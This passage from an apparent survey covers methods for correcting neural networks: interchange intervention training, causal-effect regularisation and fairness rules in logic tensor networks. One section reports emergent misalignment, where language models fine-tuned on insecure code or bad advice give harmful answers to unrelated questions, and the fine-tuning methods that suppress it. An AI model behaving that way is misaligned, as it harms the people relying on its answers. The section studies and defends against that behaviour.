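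Suppose the base is A = 0, B = 1, the source is A = 1, B = 0, and u is swapped. The causal model has A = 1 from the source and B = 1 from the base, so its output is "true". In the network, u is 0.45 and v is 0.5, which gives −0.05, or "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail like this.

One training step on this swap raises the weight of A in u from 0.45 to about 0.50, raises the weight of B in v from 0.50 to about 0.55, and slightly changes the output weights and the offset. The same swap then gives 0.13. All 32 swaps succeed, and the network's answers to ordinary inputs stay the same.

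No input produces u = 0.45 together with v = 0.5, so ordinary training could not have corrected this response. Such unnatural combinations are useful here because training sets the network's response to them, although they can mislead someone testing a finished network.

If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. This guarantee is more meaningful than a match found by searching through flexible alignment maps, because the researcher fixes the units before training. In practice, training uses a sample of pairs and the loss doesn't reach zero.

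### What the swaps teach

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on combinations missing from the training data. In one task, the network receives four handwritten digits arranged in a square. The top left digit determines which of the others is the answer: the top right if it is 0 to 3, the bottom left if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom right if it is 7 to 9. The training images never had a 1, 2 or 3 in the top right, for example, but the test included such cases. In a second task, a network turned commands such as "walk to the yellow square" into movements on a grid.

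The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the third column, the network had to predict the causal model's intermediate values, such as the digit in each position, but without any swaps.

| Test | Ordinary training | Predicting intermediate values | Swaps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in new positions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.9 | 96.0 |
| New colour and shape combination | 56.0 | 76.9 | 74.1 | 80.4 |
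| New size and shape combination | 41.7 | 39.5 | 65.7 | 74.8 |
| New direction | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 14.7 |
| Longer series of movements | 5.7 | 9.1 | 10.2 | 25.8 |

Much of the improvement on digits came from also teaching the network that a 2 is the same digit wherever it appears. The researchers did this by swapping activity between positions, for instance by moving the activity for a bottom left digit to the units for the top right. Without these swaps, test accuracy was 0.1 percent. Moving the digits between the images themselves, which requires no access to the inside of the network, achieved 90.9 percent.

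The benefit of internal swaps is clearer in a third task, where the language model BERT had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the researchers created extra training examples by exchanging phrases between sentences, BERT answered almost perfectly but still failed most of the internal swaps, so correct answers on new cases don't show that a network computes them in the intended way. With interchange training, BERT did almost perfectly on both, as long as the chosen units were in the sixth layer or later.

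The method requires a lot from the person making the correction. All three tasks are artificial, and the researchers could write a program that solves each one. They also found that the results depended substantially on which units they chose and which inputs they paired. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) extends the method to people with type 1 diabetes, and again needs a mapping between a causal diagram and parts of the network. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) says the main difference in its own approach is that it trains a learner to predict the effects of interventions without relying on a causal model from the researcher.

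### Requiring a particular effect

A loan officer who can't write a causal model of lending may still know that more savings should never raise an applicant's predicted risk. CREDO, a method described by Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2021) in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, requires only this kind of knowledge. In their example, a network predicts body mass index. If everyone in the training data with a high calorie intake also runs a lot, the network may learn that eating more lowers body mass. An expert can require that eating more raises the prediction instead. An expert could also require an effect to be zero, to level off, or to be U-shaped, like the effect of some drugs.

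CREDO turns the requirement into a slope. For one feature, the penalty on each training case is

max(0, |slope of the output − required slope| − ε)

where ε is a small tolerance. The average penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, is added to the ordinary loss. Suppose the required slope is 0, the actual slope is 0.30 and ε is 0.05. The penalty is then 0.25, and with λ = 5 this case contributes 1.25 before averaging.

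The expert must also specify whether the requirement concerns the direct effect, with all other features fixed, or the total effect. In the earlier lending example, the score was salary + 5 × balance, and applicants saved 30 percent of any raise. An extra dollar of salary raises the score by 1 directly, but by 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 in total. CREDO can enforce either, but enforcing the total effect requires knowing which features salary affects and estimating the equations that connect them.

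A protected attribute is usually required to have zero effect on the prediction. Kancheti and colleagues applied this requirement to race in COMPAS data, used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. They had no causal diagram, so they could only constrain the direct effect. The typical (root-mean-square) effect fell from 0.055 to 0.016 for African American defendants, from 0.092 to 0.018 for Asian defendants and from 0.059 to 0.011 for Native American defendants. Accuracy fell from 67.9 to 67.1 percent.

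The slope is an imperfect measure for an attribute that can only be 0 or 1. If t is the attribute and the output is 3t² − 2t³, the slope is zero at both 0 and 1, so the penalty is zero for every real person. But changing t from 0 to 1 still changes the output from 0 to 1, so one should also set the attribute to each value and compare the outputs. Kancheti and colleagues did a version of this by estimating the average output at each value after training, and the COMPAS figures above come from these estimates.

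Removing the direct effect of race didn't reliably make outcomes more equal. Disparate impact is the rate of favourable outcomes in a disadvantaged group divided by the rate in an advantaged one, so 1 means equality. With CREDO, it rose from 0.63 to 0.82 for Native American defendants but only from 0.82 to 0.83 for African American defendants, and fell from 0.95 to 0.84 for Asian defendants. Even without a direct effect of race, a network can still use other features related to race.

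For features other than protected attributes, the expert often knows the general shape of an effect but not the exact curve. CREDO then tries several curves of that shape and keeps the one that gives the best validation accuracy. On real data, Kancheti and colleagues also judged the trained network against the chosen curve. They assume that the expert is right, so a close match shows that training enforced the curve, but not that the curve is true of the world.

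### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

A language model has no input field for malice or political slant, so there is no feature whose slope one could constrain. The concept has to be found inside the model. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes an unwanted concept from the activations while the model trains on a new task. If v is a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, each activation h becomes

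h − (h · v)v

For example, if h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h · v = 2 and the result is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. The later layers receive nothing in this direction, so they can't learn to use it during training. After training, the model runs without the removal.

They used the method against emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues had described earlier that year. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This did not happen when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as teaching material. The original examples may have taught the model both to write vulnerable code and to behave like someone with bad intentions.

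*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) compares the published results with those of its own method, GRASP. The model has 32 billion parameters. It is supposed to learn to write insecure code here, so a high score in the last column is a success. This score was 39.9 percent before fine-tuning.

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Insecure code when asked for it |
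|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, directions from principal component analysis | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, sparse autoencoder features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, two passes through the data | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activations vary most. The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers. Including them makes the figure for ordinary fine-tuning 59.1 percent, so the measured size of the problem depends heavily on this choice. Concept ablation reduced misalignment with either method of choosing directions, but the model also learned less of the task.

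Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this drawback to removing the concept altogether, since the model may need it for legitimate purposes. GRASP leaves the concept in the activations and tries to keep training from increasing the model's reliance on it. It first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and examines how the weights changed. Different coding examples push the weights in different directions, but the bad intentions they share should push in the same direction each time and so dominate the total change. GRASP finds the largest component of the change in each weight matrix, then restarts fine-tuning from the original model, removing that component from every update.

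This requires no labels for the unwanted concept, but it works only if that concept dominates. A person still has to judge whether the component represents something unwanted, because in a simple task it might represent the task itself.

GRASP suppressed unwanted behavior less completely in two tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the model was fine-tuned on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7 to 0.5 percent. The other test used financial advice from Reddit in which 70 percent of the posts leaned to the political right. The model's chance of giving a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics rose from 0.34 to 0.47 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.40 with GRASP. The quality of its financial advice, scored out of 5, fell from 1.69 to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.99 with GRASP.

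### Unwanted concepts that return

If one direction is blocked, training can still use another. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw this when they applied GRASP's projection to a direction chosen with labelled answers. Misalignment was 0.6 percent after one pass through the insecure code and 3.3 percent after two.

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning to find autoencoder features that had changed. They kept 20 features for which pushing the feature further in the direction of the change made the original model misaligned, and pushing it back made the fine-tuned model less misaligned. They then fine-tuned the original model again, adding a penalty whenever one of these features moved further in the harmful direction than in a frozen copy of the original. If a feature's harmful direction is upward and its activation in the frozen copy is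 0.2, an activation of 0.5 adds a penalty of (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09, while an activation of 0.1 adds none.

After being trained to give bad financial advice, Llama 3.1 8B gave misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general questions. A strong penalty reduced this to 2.8 percent but made 12 percent of the answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after the penalised one gave a similar reduction with almost no extra incoherence. The 20 features also worked for other kinds of bad advice and for insecure code. At one setting, the penalty removed 93 percent of the misalignment on average across six domains, and the model learned its assigned task only slightly less well.

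Misalignment gradually returned with further passes through the data, even under a strong penalty or with the later layers frozen. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then replaced the activations at the penalised layer with those of the original model, which eliminated the misalignment. The harmful signal was therefore already present at that layer, in features outside the chosen 20. A new search found some of these features, and penalising them as well kept misalignment lower.

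A concept can also remain in a layer after its direction is gone. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained an image network to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds. Every landbird in the training images had a land background and every waterbird had a water background, so the network could predict the labels from the background alone. After ordinary training, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.6 percent.

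To correct this, they photoshopped 64 birds onto both backgrounds and took the average difference in activations as the background direction. They penalised the network's output for depending on this direction. One version penalises the slope of the output along it, which applies CREDO's idea to a concept inside the network instead of an input field. With such penalties at the last layer, accuracy on the worst combination rose to between 93 and 97.7 percent.

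When they kept the direction fixed, the network began to represent the background along a different one, so they recalculated the direction every 100 training steps. This correction needs pairs of images that differ only in background, and a bank may find it hard to construct two applications that differ only in, say, income stability.

For comparison, they tried removing information about the background from the activations at a middle layer. One such method, LEACE, makes the average activations equal for the two backgrounds. A new linear probe then scored only 0.59 at detecting the background, where 0.5 is guessing, but a non-linear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again.

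A two-unit example shows how this is possible. Suppose the activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for water and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for land, each equally often. The average is (0, 0) for both backgrounds, and no weighted sum separates them. But the product of the two activations is 1 for water and −1 for land, and later layers can compute it. Fel and colleagues found a similar gap between linear and non-linear probes when they projected out a single direction, as concept ablation does.

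### What each correction requires

The four methods differ in how much a person has to know, and in whether the researchers tested the change that the person wanted.

| Method | What a person supplies | What the researchers checked afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from edited rules | Changes to a short list of rules about named kernels | The student's accuracy |
| Interchange intervention training | A causal model of the task and the units for each variable | Accuracy on new combinations, and responses to swaps |
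| Causal-effect regularisation | The shape of a feature's effect, plus a causal diagram for total effects | Accuracy, and the feature's average effect on the output |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Directions that represent the unwanted concept | Answers to unrelated questions, and performance on the task |

Editing rules is probably the easiest method for a loan officer or a doctor to use. The X-ray study is the only one of these studies in which a practitioner made the correction. It also has the weakest check on whether the correction worked, because accuracy would have been about the same if the clinician's edit had not affected the student.

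## Correcting an unfair classifier

A loan officer who suspects that D treats women unfairly cannot add a rule against it until somebody has written fairness as a condition on D's outputs. The simplest candidate is demographic parity, which requires the bank to approve the same share of women as of men:

P(approved | woman) = P(approved | man)

Researchers usually report the gap between the two groups' rates. Disparate impact is the ratio of the rates. Equal rates are ideal under both measures, but the two can give different impressions. If the bank approves 30 percent of women and 50 percent of men, the gap is 20 points and the ratio is 0.6, below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 0.8. With rates of 1 and 3 percent, the gap is only 2 points but the ratio is 0.33.

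Both measures compare groups, whereas counterfactual fairness is a condition on each person. Kusner and colleagues define it for an applicant with attributes x and sex a. Every possible decision y must be equally likely whether we leave the applicant's sex alone or set it to a′ in a causal model:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | x, a)

Ŷ is the decision and A is the protected attribute. The background factors inferred from the real application stay the same, but anything that sex affects, such as salary, may change.

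Deleting the protected attribute from a classifier's inputs doesn't make the classifier fair, and can prevent it from being fair. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer predicts accidents, which depend only on how aggressively someone drives, U. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, but so do members of one race, A. If the preference for red is A + U, an insurer that uses only colour charges members of that race more for the same driving. An insurer that also uses race can calculate (A + U) − A = U and charge for aggression alone.

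The same subtraction works on students' records. Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year law school grades from race, sex, earlier grades and an entrance exam, with a root-mean-square error of 0.873. The error rose to 0.894 when they left out race and sex. It rose to 0.918, about 5 percent higher than with all the inputs, when they used only the part of the grades and exam scores that race and sex did not predict. This last set of predictions is counterfactually fair if the assumed causal model is right.

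### Equal approval rates, different treatment

A classifier can satisfy demographic parity even if every applicant would have received the opposite decision had they been the other sex. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who earns more than the average for their sex, which is $45,000 for women and $55,000 for men. The table gives each applicant's income in thousands of dollars, with two possible accounts of what they would have earned as the other sex.

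| Applicant | Income | Decision | Account 1: income | Account 1: decision | Account 2: income | Account 2: decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | lend | 60 | lend | 50 | refuse |
| Beth | 40 | refuse | 50 | refuse | 60 | lend |
| Carl | 60 | lend | 50 | lend | 40 | refuse |
| Dan | 50 | refuse | 40 | refuse | 50 | lend |

The bank lends to half the women and half the men, so it has demographic parity. In account 1, being a man adds $10,000 to anyone's income, and changing a person's sex would not change the bank's decision. In account 2, Ana works on a fixed pay scale, while Beth's employer pays men far more. If they were men, Ana would lose her loan and Beth would get one. The classifier is counterfactually fair under account 1 but unfair to all four people under account 2. As with the two models in Plečko and colleagues' example, no experiment could distinguish the accounts,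 because both predict the same incomes for men and for women.

This matters to a dispute about whether the causal definition is needed. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that a counterfactually fair algorithm also has demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with parity counterfactually fair. In their experiments, two simple methods beat three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness on fairness, accuracy and speed. Silva (2024) replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that the step from parity to counterfactual fairness depends on a hidden causal assumption. That step works if everyone keeps their rank when their sex changes, as in account 1, but not in general. Silva, who co-wrote the original definition, accepts the step from counterfactual fairness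 to parity only for the simplest causal diagrams.

Even where that step holds, demographic parity may be the wrong goal. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, a 2025 paper on a famous case of apparent sex bias in university admissions, notes that demographic parity is subject to Simpson's paradox in this case. Suppose one department admits 60 percent of its applicants and another 20 percent, regardless of sex. If 80 percent of men but only 20 percent of women apply to the easier one, the university admits 52 percent of men and 28 percent of women. Under Kusner's basic definition, this is unfair if sex influences the choice of department. Path-specific versions let people decide which routes from sex to the outcome are objectionable.

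### Five matched groups

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez used their revision loop to add a fairness rule about pairs of people to LTN. They began with simulated credit data, so they knew each customer's true quality, which was the product of four factors: income stability, income amount, restraint in spending, and consistency. The network received only job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments, which the simulation distorted by under-reporting women's errors.

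They divided the women into five equal groups by true quality, F₁ to F₅, and the men into M₁ to M₅. Five rules then required equal predictions within each matched pair of groups:

∀x ∈ F₁, y ∈ M₁: D(x) ↔ D(y), and likewise for the other four

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez report that retraining reduced disparate impact from 0.64 to less than 0.001. The number is probably a gap, for which 0 is ideal, because they had calculated differences between the sexes in Shapley values. It can't be the ratio that they define as disparate impact, because a fair ratio is 1 and 0.001 would mean that one group received almost no favourable decisions.

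A real bank doesn't know its customers' true quality, so for Adult (income), German (credit) and COMPAS (reoffending), Wagner and d'Avila Garcez formed the groups from the network's own scores. They ranked each sex (each race for COMPAS) separately and divided each ranking into fifths. A woman near the top of the women's ranking is grouped with a man near the top of the men's, even if her score is 0.3, his is 0.7 and their records have nothing in common. The rule pulls the two distributions of scores together without establishing that the people it groups are alike. In the table above, it would pair Ana with Carl and Beth with Dan, which is right under account 1 and wrong under account 2. Rosenblatt and Witter's simple methods match ranks similarly but need no retraining. They replace each score with the one at the same rank in the whole population.

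On average, accuracy was 7.1 percent higher than for FNNC, a neural network that builds fairness into its loss function in a different way, and the retrained networks met the fairness thresholds that FNNC's developers had proposed. The experiment is good evidence that such rules can make a classifier treat groups equally with little loss of accuracy. It did not measure whether any individual would have received a different decision as the other sex.

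### What the rule rewards

LTN treats D(x) ↔ D(y) as "if D(x) then D(y), and if D(y) then D(x)". For predictions of 0.9 and 0.4, the two halves have truth values of 1 − 0.9 + 0.36 = 0.46 and 1 − 0.4 + 0.36 = 0.96. Under product logic, the whole rule has a truth value of 0.46 × 0.96 ≈ 0.44.

| Predictions | Truth value of D(x) ↔ D(y) |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1, or 0 and 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.68 |
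| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.44 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 |

Two applicants who are both predicted 0.5 satisfy the rule less well than two who are predicted 0.9 and 0.7. Training can therefore raise the rule's truth value by making equal predictions more extreme, which has nothing to do with fairness. If half of some kind of applicant default, 0.5 is the right estimate for them, and a bank that sets interest rates by risk needs it. Fitting the labels counters this effect, but the rule still penalises justified uncertainty. The problem is made worse by comparing every woman in a fifth with every man in it, because the rule is then completely true only if everyone there is predicted 1 or everyone is predicted 0.

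The choice of operators can change this. Greco, Alberici and colleagues (2023), in *Declarative Encoding of Fairness in Logic Tensor Networks*, wrote parity as a single formula:

∀x (Privileged(x) → C(x)) ↔ ∀x (Unprivileged(x) → C(x))

C is the classifier's positive output. To express parity, each "for all" has to average over only one group. If both averaged over everyone, people outside each group would distort the comparison. If 80 men and 20 women all score 0.5, for example, the plain averages would be 0.6 for the men's half and 0.9 for the women's, although the classifier treats everyone alike.

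Greco and colleagues got their best results with the Gödel formula for "if", which had done worst on van Krieken's handwritten digits. The formula never lowers the condition. That was a drawback with the digits, but here the condition is membership of a group, which training cannot change. Applied to a pair of predictions, the formula also gives 1 whenever they are equal, including when both are 0.5. The other versions of "if" they tried could also make the classifier fair, but with a noticeable loss of accuracy. A plain average, with p = 1, worked better than higher values of p.

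| Dataset | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with it | Ratio in the original labels | Ratio with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.5% | 82.3% | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| COMPAS | 63.1% | 64.3% | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| German | 67.5% | 69.9% | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The improvement on Adult is substantial. But the labels in COMPAS and German already had a ratio above 0.8, so passing that threshold on them proves little. In German, 70 percent of applicants are good risks, so a bank that approved everyone would be 70 percent accurate and have a perfect ratio of 1. Greco and colleagues also chose the weight of the fairness rule separately for each dataset, and on Adult they needed about 2.7 to get close to equality.

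### Rules about generated counterfactuals

None of these rules compares a person with their own counterfactual. Heilmann, Manganini and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Counterfactual Fairness*, which they later extended, made that comparison part of LTN training. They start from a causal diagram drawn by people. A causal normalising flow, which is a generative network, learns equations that fit the diagram and the data. For a woman applying to law school, it estimates the grades and exam score she would have had as a man of the same race. The fairness rule then compares each person x with the generated counterfactuals x′:

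∀x, ∀x′ ∈ cf(x, sex): D(x) ↔ D(x′)

For yes-or-no outcomes, Heilmann and colleagues use the product formulas, so the rule again penalises two predictions of 0.5 even though they are equal. For numerical scores, they replace ↔ with 1/(1 + 0.5 × difference²), which is 1 whenever two predictions are equal. They warn that many slight differences can give the same average value as one large difference.

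Each network was trained first on the labels, and then the fairness rule was added. The protected attribute was sex for the Adult and law school datasets and race for COMPAS. Counterfactual error is the average squared difference between the prediction for a person and the prediction for their counterfactual. If every prediction were 0 or 1, this would be the share of people whose decision changes.

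| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: counterfactual error | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: counterfactual error | Law school: squared prediction error | Law school: counterfactual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTN, labels only | 78.2% | 0.160 | 67.1% | 0.156 | 0.767 | 0.096 |
| LTN, one fairness rule | 75.8% | 0.065 | 67.5% | 0.047 | 0.782 | 0.003 |
| LTN, a rule for each subgroup | 81.2% | 0.055 | 65.1% | 0.045 | 0.796 | 0.001 |
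| Ordinary training on real and generated cases | 82.5% | 0.074 | 66.1% | 0.072 | 0.771 | 0.012 |
| GAN-based method | 77.7% | 0.216 | 68.5% | 0.107 | 0.906 | 0.227 |
| DCEVAE | 83.1% | 0.109 | 66.5% | 0.188 | 0.754 | 0.210 |

The fourth row is the most useful comparison because its method uses the same generated counterfactuals as LTN and differs only in how it trains on them. The subgroup rules have lower counterfactual error than this method on all three datasets, but are about one point less accurate on Adult and COMPAS. The GAN-based method and DCEVAE generate their own counterfactuals, and DCEVAE performed much worse here than its developers had reported. Heilmann and colleagues had to modify DCEVAE's published code to run it, and found that the model had difficulty converging.

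About 76 percent of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less. A classifier that predicted this for everybody would be about as accurate as LTN with one fairness rule, and its counterfactual error would be zero. The version with subgroup rules is clearly more accurate, but its accuracy fell from 81.2 to 76.9 percent when Heilmann and colleagues doubled the weight on accuracy. Training with these rules may therefore be too unstable for a difference of a few points between methods to mean much.

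They also caution against relying on the table alone, because each method tends to do best on counterfactuals it generated itself. They ran a second test using the GAN's counterfactuals for both training and evaluation. On COMPAS, LTN still had the lower counterfactual error, 0.115 against 0.177. On Adult, its lead almost disappeared, at 0.200 against 0.208, and the fairness rule had reduced the error only from 0.231. A network's measured fairness depends on which method researchers use to estimate the counterfactuals, and nobody can observe the true counterfactuals to check the estimates.

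### Subgroups, explanations and individual questions

Training with a single rule for everyone can neglect small groups. If the rule has a truth value of 0.95 for 900 people and 0.40 for 10, the overall average is 0.94. With a separate rule for each group and equal weights, the average is 0.675, and raising the truth value for the ten has a much larger effect on it. On the Adult dataset, Heilmann and colleagues formed subgroups from sex and race. The single rule helped white men most and made predictions less fair for women whose recorded race was "other". Separate rules mostly prevented this, although the worst-off subgroup's average error was higher than with one rule (0.084 against 0.066) and varied widely between runs. A bank that offered a loan only to teachers could also restrict the rule to them.

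Another kind of rule comes from explanations. Goethals and colleagues had found that, on Adult, the change that would reverse a low-income prediction was "become a husband" more often for women than for men. To find such imbalances, Heilmann and colleagues change one feature at a time for everyone with an unfavourable prediction and count how often the prediction reverses. If a feature can't reasonably be changed and its count differs enough between groups, they add a rule that changing it must not affect the prediction for the group concerned.

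For COMPAS, the procedure found that changing age reversed predictions more often for Black defendants. Adding a rule about age for that group to the general fairness rule reduced counterfactual error from 0.047 to 0.032, but also lowered accuracy from 67.5 to 64.5 percent. The imbalance in age fell below the chosen threshold, but imbalances in other features grew, especially in the number of prior offences. The rule is also questionable because a network can satisfy it by keeping a young Black defendant classified as high-risk when their age is raised, while white defendants still benefit from being older. On Adult, rules about race, marital status and native country for men left accuracy almost unchanged, but the worst subgroup's error rose from 0.073 to 0.139 as the rules accumulated.

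After training, individuals can put questions of their own. One is whether somebody similar in their subgroup received a different outcome:

∃x: x is in my subgroup, x is close to me, and D(x) differs from my outcome

In one example, the network predicted a low income for a 23-year-old white man who had never married and did clerical work for a state government. The query returned a married 24-year-old white man with the same kind of job, the same hours and slightly less education, for whom the network predicted an income of more than $50,000. The first man could reasonably ask why marital status should affect the prediction.

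The matching case is more informative than the query's truth value, which was 0.217. LTN computes "there exists" as a kind of average, so with p = 1 a single perfect match among 100 people gives a truth value of only 0.01. Since both men belong to the same subgroup, the answer can't show discrimination by race or sex. Finding such discrimination requires querying the counterfactual rule.

Logic makes it easier to write such rules and questions, but it may not produce a fairer network than an ordinary penalty. Kestel and Kern (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Architectures for Algorithmic Fairness*, found only four studies that explicitly use neurosymbolic methods to reduce bias. They also compared an LTN fairness rule with a standard loss term, using a network that predicted whether people on low incomes had public health insurance. The gap in positive predictions between racial groups was 13.0 points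 at first, 8.8 with the LTN rule and 9.1 with the standard term, while accuracy stayed at about 79 percent. Their counterfactuals flipped only the field for race, which may be why much of the gap remained. Kestel and Kern see LTN's advantage as letting practitioners add another requirement by writing one more line of logic. Kestel also co-wrote the extended version of Heilmann's paper.

### Modelling how the data became biased

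All these methods constrain the classifier's outputs. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) instead models how the data became biased. A network predicts the fair answer, and a logic program written in DeepProbLog describes how prejudice or bad measurement turns fair answers into recorded ones. Training compares the program's output with the records, so the network can learn to predict fair answers from biased data.

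Suppose loan officers wrongly refused 20 percent of the creditworthy applicants from a poor neighbourhood. The program needs two lines:

0.2 :: bias(x) if x lives in the poor neighbourhood

approved(x) if creditworthy(x) and not bias(x)

If half the applicants from there are creditworthy, the records show approvals for 40 percent. A network trained directly on the records learns to output 0.4. The program converts a network output of h into a recorded approval with probability 0.8h, so h must be 0.5 to match the recorded rate of 0.4. After training, the bank removes the program and uses h.

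The program also changes what the network learns from each refusal. If the network gives an applicant from the neighbourhood h = 0.9, a refusal has probability 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. That includes a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 that the applicant is creditworthy and a biased officer turned them away. A refused applicant is therefore still creditworthy with probability 0.18/0.28, or 0.64, so the refusal is only weak evidence against them.

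This example has label bias, meaning the recorded decisions are wrong. Adriaensen and colleagues also model measurement bias. For example, a bank that judges job stability by days worked in the last three years underrates women who took maternity leave. In historical bias, the records are accurate but reflect an unfair past. Discrimination may have lowered someone's income, making them actually more likely to default. In that case, the program can correct the features at prediction time so that the network predicts as if that discrimination had not happened.

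On simulated data with known amounts of bias, the method performed almost as well as a network trained on unbiased data. Methods that enforce parity were also fair but less accurate. They also removed any legitimate connection between group membership and the outcome, whereas the program removed only the bias it described. Adriaensen and colleagues also used data on 856 students that included both real exam results and guesses by people whom other researchers had primed against boys. When trained on the guesses, their method predicted the real results better than the competing methods. The competitors seemed better when judged against the biased guesses, so a bank that tests corrections on its old decisions may reject the best one.

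The program needs the right probability of bias, and training alone can't determine it. Records with 40 percent approvals are consistent with 50 percent creditworthy applicants and 20 percent bias, but also with 40 percent creditworthy applicants and no bias. In the simulations, small errors in the assumed probability did little harm. Adriaensen and colleagues calculate that 184 cases with known fair labels are enough to estimate one such probability to within 10 points with 95 percent confidence. By the same formula, estimating it to within 5 points would take about 740 cases. For label bias, all of these must be people from the disadvantaged group who deserved a favourable decision. A bank would have difficulty finding them, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so it would have to lend to some people it normally refuses.

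### Disputes about causal fairness

Critics object that counterfactual fairness depends on a causal model that nobody can verify. Kusner and colleagues concede this and call such models provisional conjectures, but reply that the alternatives leave their assumptions unstated. For example, requiring only that sex have no average effect on decisions needs no counterfactuals, but the bank in the table meets that requirement even under account 2, where half the applicants gain from their sex and half lose. Anyone who rules out account 2 is making a counterfactual claim. This defence justifies stating a causal model openly, but doesn't show which one to use. Kusner and colleagues suggest requiring approximate fairness under several competing models at once. The Adult results suggest that this is worth the trouble, because they changed so much with the source of the counterfactuals.

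Some critics doubt that "had she been a man" has a definite meaning. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that we must choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to ours. Kusner and colleagues regard an intervention on race or sex as shorthand for many more specific ones, some of which are feasible. For example, researchers can change the race an employer perceives by randomising the names on job applications. Silva rejects the argument that race has too many aspects to be a cause. But the answer depends on which aspects we change. If only the employer's perception of Beth changes, her training stays the same but her salary changes. If she had been a boy from birth, she might have studied something else. A causal diagram with a single node for sex doesn't show this choice, so a bank should say which change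 it means.

The definitions of fairness also conflict. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women would repay, and a classifier approves 80 percent of those who would repay and 20 percent of those who wouldn't, whatever their sex. Its error rates are the same for both sexes, so it satisfies equalised odds. But the bank approves 50 men and 35 women, so demographic parity fails. Of those approved, 80 percent of the men repay but only 57 percent of the women, so predictive parity fails too. As Kestel and Kern explain, no imperfect classifier can satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity when the groups differ in how often they repay.

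Kusner and colleagues reply that if sex affects repayment through discrimination, the bank should predict only the part of repayment that sex doesn't cause. That part is the same on average for both groups, so the conflict becomes irrelevant. Adriaensen and colleagues model the bias directly, so they don't have to choose a definition of fairness. Both replies shift the disagreement to which influences on repayment count as unfair, and people who disagree about parity will probably disagree about that too.

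A fair prediction may not help the applicant. Silva considers two candidates with the same exam score, one of whom has a disability that makes studying harder. Suppose both scored 70, but the disabled candidate would have scored 85 without the disability and the other would have scored 60 with it. A predictor that averages each candidate's actual and hypothetical scores gives the disabled candidate 77.5 and the other 65. The higher prediction reflects what the disabled candidate achieved despite the disability, but it doesn't make the course any easier. Similarly, a business owner who faces prejudice from local customers is more likely to default, however the bank calculates the score. Rather than have the bank refuse the loan, Silva thinks someone else should share the cost of failure, for instance through public funds or tax incentives for lenders.

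## Checking that a rule is obeyed for the right reason

A rule about concepts corrects a network only if the concepts still mean what their names say after training. Training rewards the network for satisfying the rules and labels, and it may be able to do this with concepts that mean something else. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call such a solution a reasoning shortcut. Their example is a self-driving car that must stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is present, and may go otherwise:

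RedLight(x) ∨ Pedestrian(x) ↔ Stop(x)

A network predicts the two concepts from a dashcam picture x, and the rule turns them into a decision. The training data give the right decision for each picture but don't label the concepts. Suppose the network learns the concepts the wrong way round:

| In the picture | Network reports | Ordinary decision | Emergency decision | Right emergency decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
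| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light | Pedestrian | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The network makes every ordinary decision correctly, and the rule has a truth value of 1 on every picture, even though the network confuses red lights with pedestrians. The error matters when developers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. In an emergency, the ambulance waits at a red light even if the crossing is empty, and drives on when someone is in the road.

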